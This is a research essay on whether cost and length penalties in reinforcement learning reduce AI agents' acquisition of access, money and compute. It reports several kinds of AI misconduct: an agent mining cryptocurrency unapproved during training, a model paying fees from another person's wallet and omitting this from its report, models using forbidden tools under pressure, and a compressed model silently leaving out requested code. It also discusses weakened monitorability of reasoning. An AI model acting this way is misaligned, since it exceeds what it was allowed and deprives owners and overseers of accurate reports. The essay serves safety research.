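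Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, later scaled the method to large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. With just one randomly generated auxiliary goal, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats this work as part of a search for agents that have limited impact and don't seek power on their own.

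A language model with a browser and a code interpreter has too many possible states for its ability to be calculated from a short list of them. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) offer a possible substitute in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They use transcripts to estimate an agent's empowerment, which is how much its actions affect the later states of its environment. In two text-based games where they could also calculate empowerment directly, their estimates ranked states similarly to the direct calculations, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. They also tested the method on web browsing and tool use.

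This measure is an awkward basis for a charge. It rises with success on ordinary tasks, which is why Song and colleagues suggest it as a test of capability, so penalizing it might also make the agent worse at its job. It also depends on what the agent does, so it would miss resources that the agent holds but never uses, such as administrator access.

### Agents that learn from samples

All these calculations describe the behavior that would earn the most reward. Trained networks aren't optimal planners, and they learn only from what they tried during training. If no rollout includes a request for administrator access, no update makes that request more likely, however much reward it would have earned. In most of the experiments described so far, there was nothing like administrator access to acquire.

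Those who built the formal models accept much of this. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their results may have little bearing on which strategies a limited algorithm will find. Alex Turner, who worked on both the theorems and the penalty on ability, told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, that maximizing an objective seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from very capable AI. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue, without assuming optimality, that the tendency toward power extends to many ways of making decisions, including some that learn from experience, provided that changing the goal can redirect the agent's behavior.

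Training can reinforce acquiring a resource even if the agent does no planning. If one rollout in 10,000 tries a password it has come across, a run of a million rollouts would contain about 100 such attempts. If one of them solves a problem that the other 15 rollouts in its group fail, GRPO gives it an advantage of almost 4. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the size of the reward, so a penalty on right answers doesn't weaken the update in this case. The agent then becomes more likely to use the password. When the other rollouts often succeed too, the penalty can lower the advantage or make it negative.

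Remedies also depend on what the model samples, so a penalty on gaining access can only discourage attempts that occur during training. If a model never tried passwords in training, the penalty taught it nothing about them, and its behavior with passwords will depend on how far the rest of its training generalizes.

A limited agent can also become more capable. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that begins by acting at random, then learns to reach three of five end states, and finally learns to reach all five. If rewards are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, its average reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and then 5/6, even though the environment stays the same. A more capable model can get more out of the same access, so a charge that left an earlier model with nothing to gain from acquiring access may be too low for its successor.

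## What else changes when outputs get shorter

A length penalty scores only length, but each update changes the whole model, so the penalty can also affect behavior that nobody scored. Luc Feron and a co-author (2026) looked for such effects in *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, the write-up of a roughly two-week research sprint.

They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, on about 2,400 mathematics problems that Arora and Zanette had published. They followed Arora and Zanette in using a gated reward and leaving out the division by the standard deviation. The penalty counted tokens in both the reasoning and the final answer. The main runs lasted 100 steps with $\alpha$ up to 0.4, and one version of Qwen3-4B was then trained for 60 more steps at 0.6. Under the strongest penalty, output fell to about 15% of its original length. For some tests,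 they also used 7B models that Arora and Zanette had trained.

Accuracy on AIME 2025 did not noticeably fall during training. But each check used only one attempt per problem on 30 problems, so it could have missed a drop of several points.

### A cheaper plan from the first line

Feron and the co-author asked Qwen3-4B to count the spelling errors in a 2,500-token text that contained only one, "independant". Before training, the model recited the text word by word, checked each word, and got the count right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps at $\alpha = 0.4$, it was right 84% of the time.

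The trained model failed in 16 of 100 attempts, and in about 8 of those it had decided to go through the text paragraph by paragraph. This took far fewer tokens, but the model missed the misspelling and reported no errors. The other 8 failures are close to the original model's 6, so the change of plan could explain most of the drop in accuracy.

The model chose the shorter method at the start of its reasoning, before it had used many tokens. If it had only learned to write more tersely, it would still have checked every word, perhaps without commenting on the ones that were fine. The two researchers conclude that the penalty affects higher-level decisions, and that the model appears to predict how many tokens a plan will need.

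Plans that lead to short answers can also become more common even if the model never estimates their length, because training reinforces the opening tokens of a short correct answer along with the rest. Either way, the penalty has changed how the model approaches the task as well as how it words its reasoning.

The new plan of reading by paragraph may not even earn more reward in training. Any right answer keeps at least 0.6 at $\alpha = 0.4$, so checking word by word with 94% accuracy would earn at least 0.56 on average. Reading by paragraph could earn more only if it found the misspelling more than 56% of the time, and the write-up doesn't give that rate. If the rate was below 56%, the model was applying a habit that had raised its reward in mathematics to a task where it didn't, much as a model charged for searches may guess when it should look something up.

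When the researchers prompted the trained model to think step by step, it went back to checking each word. It could still do this, but had become less likely to do so unprompted.

This evidence comes from one text and 100 attempts. Chance alone would produce a ten-point gap about 2% of the time. The baseline was the model before any training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the rest of the reinforcement learning.

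Arora and Zanette did make that separation on two tests outside mathematics. In Logical Deduction, the model works out the order of a set of objects from a list of clues. CommonSenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The table shows results, averaged over three runs, for models trained on the same mathematics problems with and without the penalty.

| Test and model | No penalty: accuracy | Tokens | α = 0.4: accuracy | Tokens |
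|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Deduction, 1.5B | 39.0% | 6,212 | 24.1% | 1,326 |
| Logical Deduction, 7B | 82.2% | 3,411 | 77.7% | 1,627 |
| CommonSenseQA, 1.5B | 46.7% | 671 | 44.5% | 273 |
| CommonSenseQA, 7B | 66.2% | 623 | 65.3% | 415 |

The penalty shortened answers on both tests, although neither resembles the training problems. Accuracy fell most on Logical Deduction, where the model has to work through several clues and can't rely on recall. The size of the drop for the 1.5B model is uncertain because its accuracy without the penalty varied by about nine points between runs.

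### Code left out

Feron and a co-author also tested Qwen3-4B on tasks from a benchmark for refactoring, or reorganizing code without changing what it does. In each task, the model had to turn one method of a class into a standalone function, update any code that used the old method, and return the complete program. They ran 50 attempts per task with the original model, a model trained for 100 steps without the penalty, and their most compressed model.

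On two tasks, the compressed model did much worse. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying the class, but often stopped just before the place where the old method had been, so the later methods were missing.

None of the missing methods needed changing. To test whether this mattered, the researchers reordered the code so that one of the later methods did need an edit, and the model's performance recovered fully. The model had apparently been leaving out text it would only have copied, while still making the required edits.

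Feron and the co-author call this a nuanced form of laziness that keeps to the essence of the task. That seems generous, because the prompt asked for the whole program. A person who knows the code could restore the missing methods in a minute, but an automated tool that replaced the old file with the model's output would delete them and break anything that relied on them.

The model may have cut its answer as well as its reasoning because the penalty counted both and the model was trained on mathematics problems, where a shorter final answer is usually just as correct. A penalty on the reasoning alone might not have this effect, but the researchers didn't try one.

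Another language model checked the compressed model's reasoning for signs that it planned to leave code out. The second model couldn't detect the omissions because the reasoning didn't state the decision to leave code out.

### Curt refusals and ordinary chat

The researchers gave three models about 2,500 requests for help with fraud and deception. A language model sorted the replies into full compliance, compliance with caveats, soft refusals with an explanation, and brief, strict hard refusals. The researchers expected the penalty to increase both hard refusals and full compliance, since both avoid the extra text of a nuanced reply.

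Only hard refusals increased consistently. Calculated from the standard errors in the write-up, the increases at $\alpha = 0.4$ were about 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 8 for DeepSeek's 7B model and 3 for the Nemotron model. Soft refusals fell, while the two kinds of compliance changed only slightly and in different directions across models. The penalty therefore mostly changed how the models refused, with little effect on how often. A user whose legitimate request was refused would be less likely to learn why.

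The two researchers found almost no change in ordinary conversations. They took 100 single-message requests from WildBench, a collection of real users' chats, and compared Qwen3-4B trained at $\alpha = 0.4$ with the same model trained without the penalty. They used a language model to check the responses for confident falsehoods, confused or contradictory answers, a hostile or crude tone, and too much or too little information.

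This makes a large decline in chat quality unlikely, but a sample of 100 could easily miss a problem that affects a few percent of replies. The judge also saw only the answers, so the test can't show whether the reasoning behind them changed.

### Whether the reasoning still gives the reason

Developers can use a model's written reasoning to look for signs of misbehavior, but only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons to expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor.

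A common test of faithfulness uses planted hints. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches its answer to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the tester checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic used this test in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* and found that, on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

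Results conflict on how length penalties affect faithfulness. Arora and Zanette reported that faithfulness fell as their penalty got stronger. Feron and a co-author found that it rose, both in the two models they trained and in models that Arora and Zanette trained.

Most of the conflict comes from different definitions of faithfulness. Feron and the co-author had a language model judge whether the reasoning gave the hint as a reason for the answer. They report that Arora and Zanette instead searched the reasoning for keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any mention counted. If a model writes, "The professor says B, but I should work this out myself," and then picks B for other reasons, the keyword search counts its reasoning as faithful, while Feron and the co-author's definition does not.

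The two measures can move in opposite directions in the same model. The next table shows how, with invented figures for 100 answers that switched to the hinted option.

| What the reasoning does | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Never refers to the hint | 40 | 55 |
| Mentions the hint but gives other grounds | 40 | 15 |
| Gives the hint as a ground for the answer | 20 | 30 |
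| **Faithful if a mention is enough** | 60% | 45% |
| **Faithful only if the answer depends on the hint** | 20% | 30% |

A length penalty could plausibly cause this pattern. According to *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, open reasoning models almost always begin by summarizing the prompt, and they regularly mention the hint in that summary. A model penalized for length could easily drop the summary, which would make mentions of the hint rarer even if the model was just as open about why it chose its answer.

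Feron and the co-author also measured quite different rates depending on whether the hint was at the start, middle or end of the prompt. They had to try several positions before they could reproduce Arora and Zanette's figures, which they then matched within the margin of error for all but one model. They mainly put the hint in the middle, because this is more common in other studies and made the model switch its answer most often. The test counts only questions where the model switched, so moving the hint also changes which questions count. The hint's position therefore helps explain why the two sets of rates differ in size, while the definition better explains why the trends differ in direction.

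Both definitions are useful. The stricter one comes closer to measuring whether the model gives its real reason. But even a bare mention helps a person looking for outside influence on an answer, so the decline that Arora and Zanette found is still a loss of information.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the test itself. They argue that reasoning can leave out a hint because any short account omits much of what the network computed. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed this test counted as faithful by other measures. They also found that models mentioned hints much more often when given a larger budget at test time. This fits Arora and Zanette's result, because a length penalty in training also leaves less room to mention hints.

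### Why faithfulness might rise

The models that shortened their mathematics answers most also showed the largest gains in faithfulness on the stricter measure. This could be because short answers were already more faithful and the penalty made them more common. To test this, Feron and the co-author used the original Qwen3-4B's faithfulness at each length to calculate what its overall rate would be if its answers were as short as the trained model's. At the strongest penalty, the change in length left about 59% of the increase in faithfulness unexplained. Among answers of similar length, those from models trained with a stronger penalty were also more faithful.

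Feron and the co-author couldn't explain the rest. One possible explanation was backtracking, which they measured by how often the model wrote "wait". On mathematics, training with the penalty made "wait" rarer per token, because the longest correct answers contained more of it than the shortest. Among hinted answers of similar length, those with more backtracking tended to be more faithful, so faithfulness would be expected to fall if backtracking fell generally. But on the hinted questions, the overall rate of backtracking was about the same with and without the penalty. They speculate that a model sometimes wavers between its own answer and the hinted one until it breaks the loop by citing the hint.

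In a second test, the model saw its earlier reasoning and had to answer whether the hint had been a significant factor in its choice. It also answered a negated version of the question, so that a model inclined to say "yes" to everything wouldn't look honest. Where the reasoning had mentioned the hint, the penalized model was more likely to admit using it.

The penalized model also acknowledged this more often than the original model when both read the original model's reasoning. The penalized model hadn't written that text, so this part of the result can't come from better information about what had caused the answer. It may have become more likely to draw the obvious conclusion from a passage that mentions a hint.

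### What hint tests leave out

The same kind of training looks worse in the refactoring test, where the compressed model left out code the user had asked for and gave no warning in its reasoning. A model can therefore become more open about a professor's hint and still not disclose a shortcut.

An example from Arora and Zanette shows another way reasoning can become less informative. They asked how many more euros than pounds a traveler would get by changing $150 into each. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the model worked out both amounts in its reasoning and then repeated the sums in its answer. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the reasoning was only a three-line plan to convert the amounts and find the difference, and all the figures appeared in the answer. The model saved tokens by doing the sums once instead of twice, but a monitor that read only the reasoning would have had no calculation to check.

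Developers may be able to repair some of this damage with further training. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, list compression among the things that can weaken the link between a model's reasoning and its behavior. They trained models to produce reasoning that carries more information about the output. In three test models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor, this training restored most or all of the lost usefulness.

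### How far the findings reach

All the models in the Feron study had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers used only mathematics in the reinforcement learning of the two they trained themselves. The hint questions came from MMLU, which is fairly easy. In Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints 44% less often on the harder GPQA questions than on MMLU, and DeepSeek-R1 32% less often. The gain in faithfulness might therefore be smaller on harder material, or absent.

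In every version of Qwen3-4B, faithfulness was highest at about the same answer length and lower for shorter answers. The researchers suggest that stronger compression might reverse the gain in faithfulness by pushing most answers below this length.

The study also used only one form of penalty. A hard cap, or a charge that applies to wrong answers too, might encourage different shortcuts. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares length controls on accuracy, and a similar comparison of their side effects would help test this.

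None of the tests measured whether the models tried to acquire resources. The spelling and refactoring tasks let a model do less work, but neither gave it a chance to get more tools, wider permissions or a larger token allowance. A model that has learned to check a text by paragraph might be just as likely as before to ask for administrator access.

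## Whether cost terms curb acquisition: measures and evidence

Most experiments on charging report how much a model used, counted in tokens written or calls made. A model can use less and still acquire as much access, money or computing power as before.

Suppose a shop asks an agent to find out why its monthly sales report is wrong, and gives it permission to read the report and the sales records. The table shows four ways the work could go.

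| | Low acquisition | High acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| **Short output** | In 400 tokens, the agent sees that the report adds euros to dollars, tells the shop and stops. | In 300 tokens, the agent asks for owner rights over all the shop's systems, gets them, fixes the report and keeps the rights. |
| **Long output** | In 30,000 tokens, the agent checks a year of sales line by line, using only the files it may read. | In 30,000 tokens, the agent starts twenty subagents, obtains logins for the payroll and the bank, and leaves the subagents running. |

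A charge on tokens favors short output whether or not the agent takes too much. Suppose that before training every run is long and the agent takes too much in half of them. If training only shortens the runs, token use falls by about 99% and the agent still takes too much half the time. If training instead turns every run into a short request for owner rights, token use also falls by about 99%, but the agent now takes too much every time.

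Counts of tool calls have the same weakness and can even rank models in the wrong order. Song and colleagues, whose estimates of empowerment came up earlier, found that more capable models made fewer distinct tool calls on τ-bench. In one part of the test, the smaller models invented many invalid calls. A low count can therefore mean that a model uses its existing tools well, which isn't evidence that it would turn down additional ones.

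### Counting what the agent takes

Measuring acquisition requires a record of what the agent requested, obtained and kept. The next table lists five measures and the comparison needed to interpret each one.

| Measure | What the tester records | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded access requested | Permissions the agent asks for, whether or not it gets them | Permissions that a known solution uses |
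| Unauthorized funds or compute used | Money or processor time that belongs to someone else or serves another purpose | Zero |
| Limits extended | Attempts to raise the agent's own token, call or time limit | Whether the task fits within the original limit |
| Agents started beyond need | Subagents whose work makes no difference to the result | The same plan without them |
| Resources kept after the task | Permissions, logins, funds and running programs that the agent still holds | What it held at the start |

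Three of these measures depend on what the task needs, which a tester can check by removing the resource. Suppose an agent requests a second server in 60 of 100 runs and completes the task in 80 of the 100. If it still completes the task in about 80 of another 100 runs with no second server available, it didn't need one. If it completes only 50, some of the requests were justified.

A request for a resource can be reasonable even if it turns out to be unnecessary, just as a sensible search can confirm the model's initial answer. The fairest tests are therefore tasks whose instructions make clear from the start that the resource isn't needed.

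A tester has to record whether the task requires each resource and whether the user has allowed the agent to use it. A user may give an agent far more access than the task requires, and an agent that takes only what it needs may still take something that the user has not allowed or that belongs to someone else.

Shorter runs also make the results harder to interpret, because they give the agent fewer chances to acquire anything. Suppose a charge cuts runs from 40 steps to 20, and requests for extra access fall from two per run to one. The agent is still making requests at the same rate per step. The fall per run matters to whoever owns the systems, but it may be due only to the shorter runs. To test whether the charge makes the agent less inclined to acquire resources, the tester can offer the resource at a fixed point near the start that every run reaches.

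Adding the five measures into one score would hide the most important differences between excesses. An unneeded subagent and an unneeded administrator password would each count as one excess, although the subagent wastes a few cents and the password gives access to every file on the machine.

### The nearest evidence

A search found no experiments that vary a cost term in training and then measure acquisition, though some may exist. The closest work measures related behavior in models but doesn't vary the cost terms in their training.

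*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models break rules under pressure. Each of its 979 scenarios gives an agent a task and two tools that could complete it, one permitted and one forbidden. The instructions explain the harm the forbidden tool would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the error is not its fault. The agent then receives up to twelve messages of rising urgency, with up to twelve turns at each level of pressure. A model fails a scenario if it ever uses the forbidden tool.

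At the highest pressure, the models used the forbidden tool in 46.9% of scenarios on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 79.0%. Without pressure, most models rarely used the tool. OpenAI's o3 used it in about 2.2% of scenarios, although Qwen3 8B used it in 57.8%.

The scenarios span cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and self-proliferation, in which a model copies itself or extends its own reach. Only 35 of the 979 are classed as resource acquisition and management, and another 75 as gaining higher privileges or obtaining credentials, so the average isn't a rate of acquisition. Because the permitted tool never works, an agent can show restraint only by leaving the task unfinished. The test therefore measures what a model does when the permitted tool fails, which may differ from whether it takes extra resources when that tool works.

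One of the six kinds of pressure does involve a cost. In what Sehwag and colleagues call resource deprivation, messages tell the agent that tool calls are becoming more expensive. At the mildest level, calls cost half the usual price, and at the most severe level applied, the agent has at most one call left. That limit is effectively a cap, which gives an agent more reason to look for extra resources than a price does.

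Resource deprivation raised the use of forbidden tools, as did the other five kinds of pressure. But the deprivation messages also describe shrinking memory, less processing power, unreliable data and a slower connection, so the effect of the cost alone is unknown. The cost also appears only in the prompt, where it gives the model a reason to cut corners in that conversation. Losing reward for calls throughout training may instead create a lasting habit that appears even when the prompt mentions no cost.

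When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools harmless names but kept the same descriptions and warnings, o4-mini's rate of using them rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. A test whose tools have names like "force privilege escalation" may therefore measure a model's reaction to the name. When asked, models judged the forbidden tools unsafe more than 99% of the time on average, but many then used them under pressure. Giving a model the chance to take something is therefore a better test of acquisition than asking whether it would.

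Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, studied acquisition among agents that have to gather resources to survive. In the main setup, 25 agents, all running on GPT-4o, work in three factories and each use up about one unit of resources a day. They start with seven to nine units, roughly a week's supply, and an agent that can't cover its daily use drops out of the simulation. Agents can also give resources away or attack one another. An attacker that succeeds removes its target and takes everything the target had. With $\xi_1$ units held by the attacker and $\xi_2$ by the target, the chance of success is

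$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_1 - \xi_2)}}$$

An attacker with the same holdings as its target has an even chance of winning, and one with three more units has about a 95% chance. A surplus is therefore useful even while the agent isn't spending it, because it helps the agent win attacks and protects it from attacks by others.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 label the agents' behavior from the logs, with power-seeking and self-preservation as separate categories. This distinguishes an agent that looks for tomorrow's food from one that attacks a neighbor despite having a month's supply. The researchers also steered the agents' values with short prompts. Prompts to value power raised power-seeking and betrayal more than prompts about the other values did, and correlated with the frequency of betrayal at 0.87.

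The simulation offers little evidence about charging. Each agent's upkeep is about the same whatever it does, so restraint doesn't reduce it, and the need to meet it is a reason to acquire. The simulation also makes resources scarce. With three equal factories and the workers spread evenly, the formulas give about 17 units a day for 25 agents that need about 25 units, so from the first week some of the taking is for survival. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the upkeep or train the agents. A closer test would make the daily upkeep rise with the amount an agent holds and measure whether agents with plenty attacked less often.

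Song and colleagues come closest to measuring acquisition as it happens. They removed the automatic login from a simulated shop's administration site, so an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before starting work. GPT-4o, with a memory of one earlier step, logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid credentials and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, and the minus sign comes from the approximation. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which makes sense because a username alone doesn't give access.

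The measure detected a login that gave the agent control of a whole site after it typed only a few characters, which a token count would not have detected. The task required that login, but the estimate would presumably also rise if an agent logged in to a site it had no need or permission to use. A tester would still have to judge need and permission separately.

Low acquisition can also reflect a lack of ability. GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o without memory, never managed to log in. An experimenter who saw only their low acquisition might mistake it for restraint.

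### Two incidents

*Let It Flow* (2025) introduces ROME, an open agent model that a team at Alibaba built on Qwen3. It reports that during reinforcement learning, an agent mined cryptocurrency without approval on graphics processors set aside for the project. The prompts contained no instruction to do this, and the tasks didn't require it. The paper's account of the incident refers only to "the agent", but Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* identifies it as ROME.

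The team learned of the problem when a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The reward curves had shown no sign of it. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, then compared the times of the alerts with the training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

*Let It Flow* calls the behavior an instrumental side effect of training. "Instrumental" implies that the mining helped the agent toward some goal, but its account doesn't identify one. The mining may instead have been useless to the agent and become more likely by accident, because an action can gain credit in training when it happens to occur alongside others that lead to success. The account doesn't provide enough detail to choose between these explanations.

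On June 26, 2026, an internal OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and had to get its code running on a test version of the Ethereum network. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model needed test currency to pay the network's fees, but OpenAI had given it neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend anything. The model tried and failed to get free test currency, then paid the fees from somebody else's wallet.

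According to the logs, the model considered whether it had permission to use the account and decided that the spending was acceptable, partly because the currency had no cash value. It finished the task and left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the spending three months later, on September 25, during an audit of earlier runs. In its report on the incident, OpenAI warns that a model may decide for itself that an action is harmless and go ahead without the owner's consent.

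The two cases differ on the measures above. The mining was unauthorized and unnecessary. The fees were necessary, and the model took no more than the task required, so a measure of excess alone would not have detected a problem. A tester who relied on the model's summary would also have missed the spending, so records of acquisition have to come from the systems that manage the money, permissions and hardware.

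The OpenAI case also resembles the scenarios in *PropensityBench*, because the model did something it wasn't allowed to do after the permitted method had failed. It could instead have said that it couldn't finish without funds. If only finished tasks are rewarded, that honest answer gets no reward, just as "I don't know" gets none under a 0/1 reward.

Neither account reveals whether the model's training charged for tokens, calls or computing, so the incidents aren't evidence for or against charging. *Let It Flow* doesn't mention such a charge when describing the mining, and Grigera Naón doesn't describe how OpenAI rewarded its model. Even if a charge had been in force, a single incident couldn't show its effect, because nobody knows what the same model would have done without it. An ordinary charge on tokens and calls would also have covered only the text and commands that started the mining,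 not the processor time it used.

Collecting more incidents of this kind won't be enough to show whether cost terms curb acquisition. OpenAI's public list had reached 19 by mid-October 2026, but a list of incidents leaves out the runs in which a model could have taken something and didn't. It therefore can't be used to calculate a rate or to compare rates between charged and uncharged models.

### General thrift, or thrift in what the program counts

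A model that loses reward for needless tokens and searches during training might learn to avoid needless use of any resource, including permissions and processors. Alternatively, it might learn to economize only on the resources counted in training. It would then write and search less but take as much access as before, or more if the extra access saved tokens.

The effect of a charge can spread beyond the training tasks. Arora and Zanette's penalty and Moonshot's budgets both shortened answers in subjects that the training hadn't covered, and the penalty that Feron and a co-author used changed how a model planned its proofreading. However, all of these models were saving tokens, which the training program had counted, and nobody tested whether they would also save resources it hadn't counted.

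When researchers looked at a second resource, the model often used more of it. AdaTIR penalized its model for running code, and the model became better at working through problems in text. AdaptThink rewarded its model for skipping its reasoning, and the model did a little of that reasoning in the answer instead. These shifts between kinds of computation were small, and neither gave the model any new permission, but they show that penalizing the use of one resource can leave the use of another unchanged or increase it.

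CARE-PO's charge on tool calls also reduced the number of tokens the model wrote, because the model took fewer steps. The steps themselves did not get shorter, as they would have if the model had also learned to use fewer tokens where it could, so this result is not a counterexample.

Both readings may be partly right. A model charged for web searches during training might also use database queries sparingly, because they look similar, but still readily accept an administrator password. Nobody has measured how far such a habit generalizes.

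The two readings lead to opposite expectations in the test wallet case. A model with a general habit of thrift might have stopped when it couldn't get free currency and told the user what was missing. A model that had learned only to save tokens might have gone to the other person's wallet sooner, because repeated attempts to get free currency use tokens and calls.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

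In the basic design, researchers would train two copies of one starting model on the same tasks, with the same limits and number of updates, changing only the charge. They would then test both copies on tasks where extra resources are within reach and sometimes off limits. During the tests, neither copy would face a charge or read about one in the prompt, so any difference between them would come from training.

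The test should include some resources that the charge covered and some that it did not. Using a charge on tokens as an example, the table gives four situations and what each reading predicts for the charged model compared with the uncharged one.

| Situation in the test | If charging teaches general thrift | If it teaches thrift only in what the program counts |
|---|---|---|
| The user offers a larger token allowance that the task doesn't need | Accepts less often | Accepts less often |
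| The user offers administrator access that the task doesn't need | Accepts less often | Accepts about as often |
| Another person's account is within reach, and using it would save 5,000 tokens | Uses it less often | Uses it as often, or more often |
| The task can't be done without a login that the user has authorized | Logs in about as often | Logs in about as often |

The case involving another person's account is the most informative, because general thrift and thrift with tokens favor different choices there. The case with an authorized login serves as a control. If the charged model also stops using logins that it needs and is allowed to use, it has become timid or less able, and its restraint in the other cases is weaker evidence of general thrift.

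Researchers need to test ability separately, because some of Song and colleagues' agents couldn't log in even when the task required it. They could explicitly tell each model to use the extra resource and see whether it can. They should also give the resources neutral names, since o4-mini's behavior changed so much when a tool's name changed. The agent should have an acceptable way to stop, such as reporting that it lacks the funds, so that it doesn't have to choose between failing the task and taking the resource.

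The charged model could take extra resources less often because its answers are shorter, even if its tendency to seek resources hasn't changed. To test this, the researchers would add a third group of runs in which they ask the uncharged model to keep its answers as short as the charged model's. If it then took extra resources as rarely as the charged model did, shorter answers would be enough to explain the difference.

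A fourth group would come from a model trained with a direct penalty for unauthorized changes, like the penalty in the Nemotron 3.5 Super runs. If this model took as much as the others, the researchers would have reason to doubt that the test could detect restraint.

The number of runs needed depends on how common the behavior is. If the uncharged model uses the other person's account in 10% of runs, about 435 runs of each model would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5%. If it does so in one run in 1,000, an equal chance of detecting a fall by half would take about 47,000 runs of each. The researchers would therefore do better to choose situations in which the uncharged model uses the account fairly often.

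Extra test runs can't make up for having only one trained copy of each model. Arora and Zanette's runs on logic puzzles varied because training involves chance, and chance could easily explain a difference between one copy trained with a cost term and one trained without it. Training several copies of each would show whether the difference holds up.

All of this tests habits formed in training runs that offered nothing to acquire, as in most experiments so far. A second version would also make the extra resources available during training, so that the charge could directly affect whether the model learns to acquire them. If using another account saved tokens without penalty, updates might strengthen that behavior in the charged model and leave it rare in the uncharged one. The accounts, money and processors in such a run should be simulated and fully logged, because ROME's developers learned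 from their firewall what an agent had done with real ones.
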